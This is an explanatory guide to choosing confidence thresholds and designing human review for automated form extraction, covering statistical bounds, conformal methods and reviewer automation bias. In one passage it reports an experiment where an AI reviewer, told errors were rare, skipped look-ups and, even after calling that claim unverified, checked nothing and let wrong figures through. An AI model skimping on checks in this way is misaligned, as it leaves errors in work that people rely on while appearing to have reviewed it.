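The review threshold determines how many fields people check and how many errors get through. An organisation can set it by comparing the cost of a check with the cost of an error, by fixing a maximum error rate, or by counting the hours its reviewers have. Each method requires labelled fields to justify the choice, and a strict threshold requires surprisingly many.

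### What a check is worth

Chow's rule, in its simple form, assumes that the person who checks a field never makes a mistake. A more realistic version includes the catch rate. Let *p* be the probability that a value is right, *L* the loss if a wrong value goes through, *c* the cost of one check and *k* the catch rate. If the organisation accepts the field unread, it expects to lose (1 − *p*)*L*. If a reviewer checks the field, the organisation pays *c* and still expects to lose (1 − *p*)(1 − *k*)*L* from errors the reviewer misses. The check is worth making when it saves more than it costs:

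(1 − *p*) × *k* × *L* > *c*

The review threshold is the value of *p* at which the two sides are equal:

threshold = 1 − *c* ÷ (*kL*)

Suppose a check takes 30 seconds and costs $0.25, and reviewers catch 90% of the errors they see. If a wrong cost code takes $20 of work to correct, the threshold is 1 − 0.25 ÷ (0.9 × 20), or 0.986. If a wrong account number loses $500, the threshold is 0.9994.

The catch rate affects the threshold less than the loss does. If the catch rate fell from 90% to 50%, the $20 threshold would only drop to 0.975. The loss is also harder to estimate, because it includes the work of finding the error months later. The next section covers measured catch rates.

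The rule leaves out the right values that reviewers change into wrong ones. Suppose they do this to a share *f* of the right values they check, and each such error also causes a loss *L*. A check is then worth making when (1 − *p*)*kL* − *pfL* > *c*. If reviewers wrongly change one right value in 1,000, the threshold for the $500 field falls from 0.9994 to 0.9983, and checking the field when *p* is above that level costs more than it saves. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper, includes these false corrections among the things an organisation should measure before it relies on its reviewers.

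Like Chow's rule, this rule needs calibrated scores. A team with raw scores can still use it to find the error rate above which checking saves money, which is 1.4% for the $20 field. The team can then use its labelled fields to find the score below which errors exceed that rate.

### The risk-coverage curve

A *risk-coverage curve* shows every threshold at once. To draw it, a team sorts its labelled fields from the highest score to the lowest, accepts them one by one, and plots the accepted-field error rate against coverage. For the invented batch of 20,000 fields, five points on the curve might look like this:

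| Coverage | Accepted fields | Errors among them | Accepted-field error rate | Error rate in the group just added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10,000 | 30 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 70% | 14,000 | 70 | 0.50% | 1.0% |
| 85% | 17,000 | 160 | 0.94% | 3.0% |
| 95% | 19,000 | 480 | 2.5% | 16% |
| 100% | 20,000 | 800 | 4.0% | 32% |

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two standard ways to choose a threshold. A team can set the highest error rate it will tolerate and maximize coverage within that limit. Here, a 1% limit allows 85% coverage. Or the team can fix the coverage and minimize the error rate. If the reviewers can read only 1,000 fields, coverage has to be 95%, and 2.5% of the accepted fields will be wrong.

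When document quality drops, such as during a week of bad scans, a fixed threshold sends more fields to reviewers and the queue grows. A fixed workload keeps the queue the same length but lets more errors through unnoticed.

The cost rule can give a different threshold from both, because it depends on the error rate within each group of fields (the table's last column), while an error limit depends on the overall error rate among accepted fields (the column before it). If an error costs $20, checking a group saves money when more than 1.4% of its fields are wrong. The group between 70% and 85% coverage has an error rate of 3%, so checking its 3,000 fields costs $750 and saves $1,620 in errors. A team that aims for a 1% error rate overall accepts those fields without review, because the first 70% of fields are accurate enough to keep the average within that limit.

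The curve also leaves out the errors that reviewers miss. *BatteryLake* (2026), which describes a system for collecting data on ageing batteries, calculates the error rate in the finished data as the accepted-field error rate times coverage, assuming that reviewers are always right. For the batch at 85% coverage, that gives 0.8%. If reviewers catch 90% of the errors in the fields they check, another 64 errors remain and the error rate is 1.12%.

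When reviewers' time is limited, the choice of fields to send them should depend on what an error would cost as well as on the score. A job description with a 30% chance of being wrong may cost $5 to fix later, while an invoice total with a 2% chance of being wrong may cost $500. If reviewers catch 90% of errors, checking the description saves $1.35 on average and checking the total saves $9. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues more generally that priority should depend on how likely an answer is to be wrong, whether a reviewer can fix it, how much harm the error would do and what the check costs. In the paper's own test, with enough review for 20% of the answers, this ranking did about as well as ranking by risk alone on one measure and better on another. That advantage depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error reviewers can fix. On a form where every error costs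 about the same, ranking by score is good enough.

A better scorer allows more fields to be accepted without review at any given error rate. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted fields from invoices and advertising order forms with two models. Using the models' own stated confidence, their bank's procedure could accept only 0.1–7.0% of the fields with an error rate of at most 10%. With a trained classifier that used the legibility of the page, the position of the value and a set of rule checks, it could accept 49–72%. The comparison between the scorers is more useful than the coverage figures, because a 10% error rate is far too high for the payments Jin and colleagues have in mind, where they call a single misread account number a critical error.

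### How many labelled fields a low error rate needs

The curve is only an estimate, so the team also has to calculate an upper bound on the true error rate. If *e* of *n* accepted labelled fields are wrong, the *exact binomial upper bound* at 95% confidence is the rate *r* at which a sample would contain *e* errors or fewer just 5% of the time:

P(at most *e* errors in *n* fields, if the true rate is *r*) = 0.05

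With no errors, the left side is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, and the solution is very close to 3 ÷ *n*, which is called the *rule of three*. If a team finds no errors in 300 fields, it can be 95% confident that the true error rate is no higher than about 1%. With one error the 3 becomes 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3.

Kumar reports that ExtractConf reaches 99.1% accuracy at 80% coverage. His test had 267 fields, so about 214 were accepted, with about two errors. Even if we take this result at face value, the upper bound on the error rate is near 2.9%, about three times the reported 0.9%.

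But 99.1% accuracy is impossible at that coverage, as shown earlier. At least 18 of the 214 accepted values (8.4%) must have been wrong, which puts the upper bound on the error rate at about 12%. If the 99.1% describes only the top confidence band, with, say, one error in 110 fields, the upper bound for that band is about 4.2%. None of these error rates is low enough to justify leaving invoices unread.

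The binomial formula also assumes that the fields are independent, but fields from the same form are not. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, measured how much errors clustered in receipts and two collections of forms. Because of the clustering, the labelled fields carried about half as much information as the same number of independent fields would. The *design effect*, the number by which the field count must be divided to correct for this, ranged from 1.84 to 2.45. If it were 2 for Kumar's invoices, his 214 fields would count as 107, and the bound of 2.9% would rise to about 4.4%.

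For the field where an error costs $500, the cost rule allows an error rate of up to 0.056%. By the rule of three, showing that the accepted fields meet this level takes about 5,400 labelled fields with no errors, or nearly 11,000 with a design effect of 2. The $20 field needs about 216, or 432 with the same design effect. This test measures only the average error rate across accepted fields, and those just above the threshold probably have a higher one.

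Most organisations don't have that many labels for one field, so they often send critical fields to a person whatever the score. Box, which sells document storage, advises its customers to do this. A reviewer may also change a correct value to a wrong one, so it helps to add a check that doesn't depend on anyone's reading, such as a program that compares the account number with the one on file for the supplier.

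### Why trying many thresholds breaks the bound

The binomial bound holds for a threshold that the team chose before looking at the labels. In practice, a team tries dozens of thresholds on the same labelled fields and keeps the loosest one that passes. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so trying many thresholds makes it more likely that at least one bound is too low. Keeping the loosest one that passes also favours thresholds that, by chance, show fewer errors on the labelled fields than they would on new ones.

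Using no bound at all is worse, and it is common. Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, had two models extract findings from 100 chest X-ray reports. They set the lowest threshold at which no more than 10% of the accepted findings in one half of the data were wrong, then tested it on the other half. The error rates there were 12.4% for GPT-4.1 and 13.0% for Llama 4 Maverick. A threshold that only just meets the target on one sample leaves no margin for variation between samples, although Shrestha and Kim describe the method as a guarantee. Similarly, in *DelistBench* (2026), a test of models that fill in a database of company delistings, a threshold set for 5% error resulted in 6.8% with GPT-5.6 Luna.

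The *Bonferroni correction* fixes the bound by dividing the 5% among the thresholds. With 20 candidates, each has to pass at 0.25%, so when a check of n accepted fields finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 6/n instead of the rule of three's 3/n. This is acceptable for a short list but far stricter than necessary for a long one, because neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same fields and so their bounds tend to hold or fail together.

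*Fixed-sequence testing* avoids most of the waste. The team writes down its candidate thresholds before it sees the labels, usually from the strictest to the loosest, and tests them in that order at the full 5%. It stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed. Here is an invented example with an error limit of 2%:

| Threshold | Accepted labelled fields | Errors | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound | Result |
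|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 600 | 2 | 0.3% | 1.0% | Pass |
| 0.98 | 1,000 | 6 | 0.6% | 1.2% | Pass |
| 0.97 | 1,300 | 13 | 1.0% | 1.6% | Pass: use this one |
| 0.95 | 1,500 | 24 | 1.6% | 2.2% | Fail: stop |
| 0.90 | 1,700 | 33 | 1.9% | 2.6% | Not tested |

A team that looked only at the observed rates would have chosen 0.90.

The team can test several thresholds without a correction because it can't choose one that misses the target unless it first wrongly passes the earliest such threshold on its list. The chance of that is at most 5%. This argument no longer works if the team reorders the list after seeing the labels. The first candidate also has to accept enough labelled fields. For a 2% limit, it needs at least 149 even if none is wrong, so a first candidate that accepts only 100 fails and ends the search.

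This is one case of a general framework that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) set out in *Learn then Test*. For each setting of a system, they test the hypothesis that its error rate is too high. They calculate how surprising the labelled results would be if that were true, and keep the settings for which they can reject the hypothesis after correcting for the number of tests. The framework works for any error measure that can be estimated from labelled examples, and for several limits at once, such as one on the error rate for amounts and another on the error rate for dates. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives a short version for accepting or rejecting single answers, which uses the same scan from strict to loose with the exact binomial bound.

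After choosing a threshold, a team should test it once on forms that weren't used to choose it. If it fails, adjusting it until it passes would turn the final test into more tuning data. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation* rules this out. Under its policy, if no threshold meets every limit, the system does not qualify to have its answers accepted unread.

### A promise about the average

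*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that needs fewer labels but gives a weaker guarantee. The method uses a loss for each field that cannot rise as the threshold gets stricter. The error rate among accepted fields can't serve as this loss, because a stricter threshold can remove correct values and leave a wrong one. In the ten-field example from the previous section, a threshold of 0.80 accepts six fields, one of them wrong (17%), while a threshold of 0.92 accepts four fields, including the same wrong one (25%).

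A team can count wrong accepted values as a share of *all* fields instead, since that share never rises when the threshold does. If *n* is the number of labelled fields, the procedure takes the lowest threshold at which

(wrong accepted values + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ limit

The extra 1 allows for the next field being wrong. With 2,000 labelled fields and a limit of 1%, the threshold may let through at most 19 errors. An exact binomial test at 95% confidence, for one threshold chosen in advance, would allow only 12.

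The difference comes from what each method guarantees. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, the expected loss in conformal risk control is an average over both the new case and the labelled sample. If many teams each drew their own labelled fields and followed the procedure, their error rates would average no more than 1%, but an individual team's rate could well be higher. With Learn then Test, at least 95% of the teams would have error rates of no more than 1%.

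Conformal risk control can be extended to losses that go up and down as the threshold changes. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes replacing the loss at each threshold with the worst loss at that threshold or any stricter one. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead bases the guarantee on stability, which roughly means that adding or removing one example barely changes the threshold.

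Gurram compared weaker and stronger promises on 13,859 fields that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from 800 receipts. It was a hard test, with only 49% of the values marked right. The limit was a 10% error rate among accepted fields, and each result is an average over 40 random divisions of the receipts:

| What the procedure promises | Coverage | Accepted-field error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit on average | 31.8% | 9.6% |
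| Within the limit with high probability, if fields are independent | 17.1% | 6.8% |
| The same, with an allowance for clustering | 14.0% | 5.1% |
| Within the limit with high probability, with whole receipts as the independent units | 6.0% | 2.0% |

The first procedure met the limit on average but exceeded it in 47.5% of the divisions. An organisation sets its threshold once, from one sample, so with this procedure the accepted fields had nearly an even chance of exceeding the limit. The last procedure is the only one whose assumptions match how documents arrive, and it sends 94% of the fields to people. It also limits a slightly different figure, the average of the error rates on each receipt. Part of the drop after the first row comes from a simpler scorer, so the table overstates the effect of a stronger guarantee.

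Three annotators then checked fields that the first procedure had accepted and found that only 1.3% were wrong. The automatic labels had marked many correct values as errors. Better labels would probably have raised coverage in every row, so cleaning the labels is an easier first step than choosing a more sophisticated statistical method.

Gurram also shows that a team can easily lose the guarantee by accident. When he trained the scorer and set the threshold on the same fields, coverage rose to 41.6%, but the error rate was 12.7% and exceeded the limit in 95% of the divisions. A scorer overfits the fields it was trained on, so a threshold set on those fields looks safer than it is. Training on some receipts and setting the threshold on others brought the error rate down to 9.2%.

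Tied scores caused the opposite problem. A fault in data collection left one signal at zero for every field, and many fields ended up with the same score. The smallest group that any threshold could accept then had 245 fields and an error rate of 11.4%, so no threshold met the limit. Scorers that give most good fields the same score, such as repeated runs and CONSTRUCT, can have the same problem.

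### What the promise leaves out

None of these guarantees applies to a particular form or a particular kind of field. Rombach and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy* (unrelated to the cheque study with the same main title), show how large the gap can be. They trained LayoutLMv2, an older and smaller document model, to label each piece of text on photographed receipts, for example as a product price or a telephone number.

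They used *conformal prediction*, which returns a set of possible answers instead of one. On 100 labelled receipts, they found the cut-off that kept the right label in the set 98% of the time. For new text, the set contains every label that meets the cut-off. A field can skip review if its set has one label, but goes to a person if the set has several.

On 472 test receipts, 98.3% of the sets contained the right label, as promised, and 70% had only one label. The rate was 99.5% for product prices but 90.6% for the words that introduce a tip. On 41.44% of the receipts, at least one set missed the right label, because a receipt has about 40 words and each adds a chance of error. Deciding whether a whole form can skip review therefore needs a separate test.

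The guarantee also applies to all the sets together, but the organisation accepts only those with a single label. In this test the single-label sets were right as often as the rest, though the method does not ensure this. Raising the target from 98% to 99% reduced the share of single-label sets from 70% to 8.36%, and a 99.5% target left none to accept.

In *DelistBench*, only 3.7% of Gemini 3.6 Flash's accepted records were wrong, but most of the accepted records correctly reported that there was no event. Among accepted records for companies that did have an event, the tested models were wrong 44–71% of the time. Forms with many optional fields have the same weakness, because fields that are easy to leave blank correctly can make up most of the accepted fields and keep the average error rate low while invented values are accepted without review.

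All the guarantees also require that new forms resemble the labelled ones. The usual condition is *exchangeability*, which means that the order of the forms carries no information, so the next form could just as well have been in the labelled sample. A new supplier or a new model breaks this condition. A threshold can then meet its limit in March and miss it in June without any change in the scores that would alert the team. *A Gentle Introduction* describes a partial remedy that gives recent labelled examples more weight than old ones, but this reduces the effective number of labels and increases the uncertainty.

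### One threshold or several

If every field shares one threshold, accurate fields can make up for bad ones. Shrestha and Kim also had GPT-4.1 extract 110,664 items from drug labels, with a second model judging whether each was right. Only 2.3% were wrong, so with a limit of 5% a single threshold accepted everything. With a threshold for each section of the label, the results ranged from one extreme to the other:

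| Section of the drug label | Items | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse reactions | 63,442 | 0% |
| Contraindications | 2,109 | 41.5% |
| Drug interactions | 7,251 | 59.8% |
| Use in children | 1,954 | 100% |

About a quarter of the items on use in children were wrong, and no threshold could bring their error rate below 5%. They made up less than 2% of all items but about a fifth of the errors, and the single threshold would have accepted all of them.

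The cost rule gives another reason for separate thresholds. Even with perfectly calibrated scores, a field where an error costs $500 needs a stricter threshold than one where an error costs $20.

Separate thresholds need many labels, however. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% takes about 300 error-free labelled fields per threshold, or 6,000 for a form with 20 fields. Across 20 such tests, one threshold may still miss its limit. To be 95% confident that all 20 hold, a team has to test each at 99.75% confidence, which doubles the labels to about 12,000.

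Setting separate thresholds for different groups of fields therefore helps only in some cases. Gurram compared a single threshold with separate ones for fields grouped by how clearly a program could find the value on the page. The separate thresholds gave higher coverage for Claude Sonnet 5 on the receipts. The advantage disappeared with two other models on the same receipts, and a single threshold did better on easier documents. He concludes that groups help when a single threshold can't meet the limit. If a trained scorer already takes the type of field into account, splitting the labels again adds little and can reduce coverage.

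For most forms, a sensible compromise is to sort the fields into three or four groups by how serious an error would be, with a separate group for any field that has much worse results than the rest on the labeled data. A rare field with too few labels to test should go to a person until there are more.

### Two bands or three

With one threshold, reviewers treat all flagged fields alike, whether the score is 0.95 or 0.10. A second, lower threshold divides the fields into three bands. The organisation accepts the model's values in the top band. In the middle band, a reviewer sees the model's value and confirms or corrects it. In the bottom band, a person enters the value from the document without seeing the model's value.

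Entering a value takes longer than confirming one, but the typist can't be swayed by a wrong suggestion. Let *d* be the extra cost of entering a value and *e* the share of entered values that are wrong. Confirming leaves an expected loss of (1 − *p*)(1 − *k*)*L*, which grows as the model's value becomes less likely to be right. Entering leaves *eL*, whatever the model wrote. Entering afresh is therefore better when

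(1 − *p*)(1 − *k*) > *e* + *d* ÷ *L*

With a catch rate of 90%, a loss of $20, an extra cost of $0.35 and a typing error rate of 1%, the lower threshold is about 0.73. The threshold depends heavily on the typing error rate. At 5%, close to what Conklin found for the census fields that people keyed, it falls to about one third, and few fields would be worth typing again. A program can reduce typing errors by comparing the typed value with the model's and flagging the field for a second look when they differ.

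For its own scores, Box suggests that customers accept values at 0.90 or above, "verify" those from 0.70 to 0.89 and "review" those below 0.70. It doesn't explain how verifying differs from reviewing, and it tells customers to adjust the limits to their own risks. They should, because the right limit depends on how much an error costs. If the scores were true probabilities, and a check cost $0.25 and caught 90% of errors, accepting a value at 0.90 without a check would be justified only if an error cost less than about $2.80.

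The lower threshold affects the cost and quality of the review work, so a team can start with a rough value and adjust it as they learn how their reviewers perform. Only values above the upper threshold go through unread, so the team should use most of the labelled fields to test that threshold.

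## Keeping reviewers from approving without checking

Most of the calculations so far assume that reviewers correct 90% of the wrong values they see, but measured catch rates are usually lower. A reviewer who approves a field without looking at the document leaves any error in place, and the organisation's records still show that a person checked the field.

### How many errors people catch

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to form review. The researchers showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a value, "according to the AI", for a particular year and category of emissions, and the worker had to decide whether the value was correct. The researchers had chosen the values themselves, so they knew which were wrong and why.

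The workers caught 82% of the values with wrong digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the values that broke a rule about which emissions to count, even though the rules appeared on every screen. They also rejected correct values. To judge one of these, workers had to know the difference between two ways of measuring emissions from electricity, and only 21% of answers for that table were right.

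These workers earned £1.95 for the whole task and had only a short tutorial, so trained staff should do better, especially on the rules. But the test was in some ways easier than form review, because each table fitted on one screen and four of the seven values that counted towards the results were wrong, which gave people good reason to be suspicious.

The catch rate on a real form therefore depends on what kinds of errors reach the reviewer. Suppose 20% of the wrong values have a wrong digit, 40% come from the wrong place in the document and 40% break a rule. With the rates above, reviewers would catch about 60% of them. In the invented batch of 1,000 forms, they would correct about 380 of the 640 flagged errors and miss 260. Together with the 160 errors among the accepted fields, the missed errors would leave 2.1% of the finished data wrong, compared with 1.12% if reviewers caught 90%.

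Most other measurements come from medicine. Fox and colleagues, who found that model judges are poor at noticing omissions, also collected published results on people. They cite Biro and colleagues (2025), Bedi and colleagues (2026) and Shen and colleagues (2026), as well as the results of two physicians tested on MEDEC, a set of clinical texts with known errors.

| Study | Task | Result | Difference from form review |
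|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients, with planted errors | Caught about a quarter to a third of the errors | Free text instead of separate values |
| Bedi and colleagues | Clinicians reviewed text with the source document beside it | Found 50.4% of omissions | Measures omissions only |
| Shen and colleagues | Twelve radiologists looked for missing words | Caught 42–92%, with an average of 61.8% | The surrounding text can reveal a missing word |
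| MEDEC | Two physicians judged whether each text contained an error | Right about 81% and 69% of the texts | No source document; the figures include texts without errors |

The physicians in Biro and colleagues' study caught missing facts about as often as incorrect ones. *For the record*, a review of automated clinical notes, suggests that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to recognise what is absent. Both may be right, since the physicians missed most errors of either kind. *For the record* also reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, the most encouraging figure for human review. A language model's mistakes may be harder to catch, though, because they usually read well, whereas a misheard word often leaves a sentence that makes no sense.

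Individual reviewers also differ greatly. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), clinical annotators were given suggested labels, some of them wrong. The median annotator accepted 17% of the wrong labels unchanged, but one accepted 8% and another 58%. Annotators who trusted wrong labels also tended to trust wrong selections of text, but how much they trusted them was not significantly related to how accurately they had annotated in an earlier stage. Testing how well applicants fill in forms may therefore not show who is good at checking them.

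Expertise and training only partly protect reviewers from accepting wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the evidence on physicians who work with AI. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, and the radiologists' accuracy fell when the suggestions were wrong. In another trial, incorrect advice from a model misled physicians despite their training in AI literacy. Sánchez treats such findings as provisional because they come from single or limited studies. The larger randomised trials in the review are more favourable, and in one of them AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women screened. The two sets of results are compatible because the averages in the large trials include all the cases where the AI was right. A review queue consists of the fields where the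 model is most likely to be wrong, so the studies of wrong advice are more relevant to it.

### Trust, rarity and misplaced attention

Automation bias can arise in several ways, and each needs a different remedy. One possible cause is a run of correct values that teaches reviewers to trust the model. Beck and colleagues tested a short run by giving half of the workers three correct values first and the other half three wrong ones. The two groups did not differ meaningfully in how they handled the next seven values.

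Three values are very few compared with the number a reviewer would check over months of work in which four out of five flagged fields are right. The workers' existing opinions of AI and automation mattered more. About 1,200 of them had answered a survey a week earlier, and those with favourable views missed more errors. The sceptics were more accurate overall, though they also changed more correct values.

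Errors can also be so rare that careful checking seems pointless. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives a mathematical model of checking that helps to separate this from misplaced trust. He assumes that finding an error takes a random amount of time with an average of *t*. A reviewer who checks for time *V* then finds an error that is present with probability

1 − e^(−*V* ÷ *t*)

Let *q* be the share of values that are wrong, *L* the time lost if an error gets through and *R* the time needed to correct one. The checking time that minimises the total time spent, including the later losses, is

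*V* = *t* × ln(*q* ÷ *q*₀), where *q*₀ = *t* ÷ (*L* − *R*)

If the share of wrong values, *q*, is below *q*₀, checking isn't worth the time. Above *q*₀, the reviewer misses a share *q*₀ ÷ *q* of the errors.

Suppose finding an error in a flagged field takes 15 seconds on average, correcting it takes one minute, and missing it wastes 20 minutes. Then *q*₀ is 1.3%. The table compares three reviewers. The first knows that 21% of the flagged values are wrong, the second wrongly believes that only 2.1% are, and the third works with a model that makes a tenth as many errors.

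| Values really wrong | Reviewer's belief | Checking time | Catch rate | Errors missed per 1,000 fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 21% | 42 seconds | 94% | 13 |
| 21% | 2.1% | 7 seconds | 38% | 132 |
| 2.1% | 2.1% | 7 seconds | 38% | 13 |

The second and third reviewers behave identically and have the same catch rate. But the second reviewer's trust is misplaced and lets ten times as many errors through, while the third uses their time sensibly. A low catch rate is therefore more worrying when the flagged fields contain many errors. The table also illustrates Lijo's more surprising result that, as long as checking is worthwhile, a better model saves time but leaves the same number of errors in the finished work.

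People are unlikely to adjust their effort this neatly. Lijo's formulas also fit a search through a long document better than a side-by-side comparison of two numbers, which has a natural end. The third reviewer's low catch rate comes entirely from a deliberate choice to spend less time, but people can miss more without deciding to hurry. Research on visual search by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), which Lijo cites, suggests that people miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare.

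Lijo tested some of his predictions in an experiment, but the reviewer was an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the results don't show how people behave. It checked short financial briefs, each with nine figures, and could look up the true figures in company filings. Its instructions were to count each look-up as three minutes lost and each missed error as ten hours lost. Of the 40 briefs, 30% contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it let no errors through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer look-ups per brief, and nine of the 40 briefs still had a wrong figure after review. Whenever a look-up exposed an error, the reviewer corrected the figure.

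A warning barely helped. In another test, Lijo told the AI reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing. If people respond similarly, posters reminding staff to be vigilant will achieve little. This reviewer's only problem was failing to check, whereas people can check and still be wrong, as Beck and colleagues found with the emissions rules.

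Flags can also distract reviewers from errors elsewhere on the form. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) studied highlighting in machine translations from English into Italian and Dutch. In the main test, 24 professional translators corrected the same 64 documents. Some translators saw plain text, and others saw highlights over words likely to be wrong. The highlights came from the agreement of other translators, from a program trained to find errors or from the translation model's own uncertainty.

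With highlights, the Dutch translators edited about a third less text overall. Sarti and colleagues also worked out how often the translators without highlights had edited the same passages. Their ratios imply these approximate rates for Dutch:

| Source of the highlights | Highlighted text edited, highlights visible | Same text edited, highlights hidden | Other text edited, highlights visible | Same text edited, highlights hidden |
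|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other translators | 26% | 28% | 6% | 11% |
| Trained program | 24% | 28% | 7% | 12% |
| Model's uncertainty | 20% | 22% | 8% | 12% |

The translators who saw highlights edited the marked words about as much as those who didn't, but they edited far less of the unmarked text. The Italian translators, by contrast, edited more than twice as much text when they saw highlights, including more of the unmarked text. With only three translators for each type of display in each language, individual habits may explain some of these differences.

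The study also found a benefit from highlighting. Translators with highlights edited 16–20% more of the 13 serious errors the researchers had planted, such as reversed numbers and negated statements, than translators without. Most of these errors were highlighted, however, so this is mainly evidence that flags help people find flagged errors. For errors that aren't flagged, Sánchez's review includes evidence that readers were less accurate when the AI had missed a cancer. If a screen shows the whole form with some fields in yellow, an organisation shouldn't count on reviewers to notice mistakes in the unhighlighted fields.

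### What the review screen should show

On many review screens, approving a value takes one click, while correcting it means finding and typing the right one. Beck and colleagues tested the effect of this imbalance by requiring half of the workers to enter the correct value whenever they rejected one. These workers rejected fewer values and missed more errors, but they also changed fewer correct values. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other workers, but the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors.

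Whether the extra work of correcting a value does harm therefore depends on whether missing an error is worse than rechecking a correct value. For a payment, a missed error may cost far more than a needless second look, so the screen should let a reviewer mark a value as wrong with one click and pass it to someone else. Someone still has to correct the value, but the reviewer can flag it without doing that work. A screen can also offer other candidate values from the document as buttons, which makes correcting almost as quick as approving.

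An "approve all" button makes it even easier to approve without checking. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) notes that most commercial writing tools let people accept AI suggestions in a batch. In the main part of its experiment, students had to decide on each suggestion separately. A review screen should likewise require a separate decision for each flagged field. This takes a few seconds per form and gives the organisation a record for every field.

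The most useful thing to put beside a value is the passage it came from. By Lijo's formulas, if seeing the passage halves the average time needed to find an error, from 15 seconds to 7.5, the best checking time in the example falls from 42 seconds to 26 and the share of errors missed falls from 6% to 3%. Few other measures make review both faster and more accurate. The main difficulty is getting reliable passage locations from the extraction system.

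But the model also chooses the passage. If it has put the delivery date in the invoice date field, a screen that shows only "12 March 2024" makes the mistake look like a confirmed answer. The screen should show enough of the page for the reviewer to see the label, and preferably the whole page with the passage marked. Fox and colleagues had a similar problem when a physician on their team checked some of their results. For eight of ten questions about supposed omissions, they had printed only part of the clinical note, and the physician could not answer two of those because the missing fact might have been in the rest of the note. For the same reason, a reviewer who has to confirm that a field should be blank needs the whole document.

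Showing the source also helps reviewers catch some errors more than others. The workers in Beck and colleagues' study could see the full table but still missed most of the values that broke a rule. For fields with such rules, the screen should show the one relevant rule beside the value as a question, such as "Does this amount include tax?"

### Hiding the model's value

A reviewer who enters a value before seeing the model's can't just agree with it. Fox and colleagues call a person's agreement with a displayed machine answer an "endorsement", meaning that someone looked and did not object, and reserve "measurement" for answers given without seeing the machine's. An approved field in an ordinary review queue is an endorsement. In their check, the physician agreed with all 24 of the machine decisions that the questions displayed. When the same physician graded the seriousness of 20 facts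 without seeing the machine's grades, 14 of the grades matched. The tasks were different, so the contrast doesn't prove that seeing the answers caused the agreement.

Having the reviewer enter a value before seeing the model's, as in the lowest of the three bands in the previous section, gives much stronger evidence, because two independent readings rarely contain the same mistake. The person and the model can still agree on a wrong answer if both misread a smudged digit or if the field's description is ambiguous.

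Entering all 3,000 flagged fields in the batch would cost $1,800 at the rates used in the previous section, compared with $750 for confirming them. Outside the lowest band, this method therefore suits only a few critical fields, such as account numbers and doses.

A quicker compromise is to show the reviewer the document and reveal the model's value only after they click where the answer appears. This takes a few seconds and ensures that the reviewer has at least looked at the page. A team would have to test whether it helps reviewers catch more errors on its own forms.

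### Showing scores and reasons

Reviewers can check a field without seeing its confidence score. Showing a score such as 0.93 beside a value encourages them to approve it, and if the scores are badly calibrated, it gives them the same false belief that made Lijo's AI reviewer stop checking.

Hiding the score also has a drawback, because reviewers can no longer use it to decide where to spend their time. Instead, the organisation can tell reviewers how often flagged fields are wrong, using figures from labelled fields, and put the fields with the lowest scores in a separate queue for fresh entry. It can also replace the number with the reason for the flag, such as "digits hard to read" or "two possible dates on this page", so that reviewers know what to look for without being given an answer. The fields should appear in random order within a session, or reviewers will soon learn that the later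 ones are nearly always right.

The model's explanation for its answer is more of a risk. An explanation can expose a mistake, as when the word "psoriasis" appears beside a decision to exclude a patient from treatment, but it can also persuade the reviewer. Beck and colleagues cite Spitzer and colleagues (2024), who found that misleading explanations made people perform worse even when the AI's suggestion was correct.

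The screen should leave out explanations for values copied straight from the page, because the reviewer doesn't need them. For inferred values, it should show the reasoning as steps the reviewer can check, such as "invoice date 12 February, plus 30 days". A paragraph of fluent prose takes longer to read and gives the reviewer less to test. Showing the explanation only after the reviewer has seen the passage gives them a chance to form their own view first.

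Reviewers could also be asked to write their own reasons, but if a sentence takes 30 seconds to write, it doubles the time needed for a 30-second check. The rule also has to apply equally to approvals and corrections, because when only one requires extra work, people tend to choose the other, as they did in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

### Planting errors

A *planted error* is a wrong value that the organisation puts in the review queue on purpose, to find out whether reviewers notice it. This is the most direct way to measure the catch rate, because the organisation knows the right answer. It takes five steps:

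1. Choose some labelled fields.
2. Replace some of the values with wrong ones of the kinds that the model really produces.
3. Mix them into the normal queue so that reviewers can't tell them apart.
4. Have a program restore the correct value after the review, before anything else uses the record.
5. Show reviewers the errors they missed, with the relevant part of the document.

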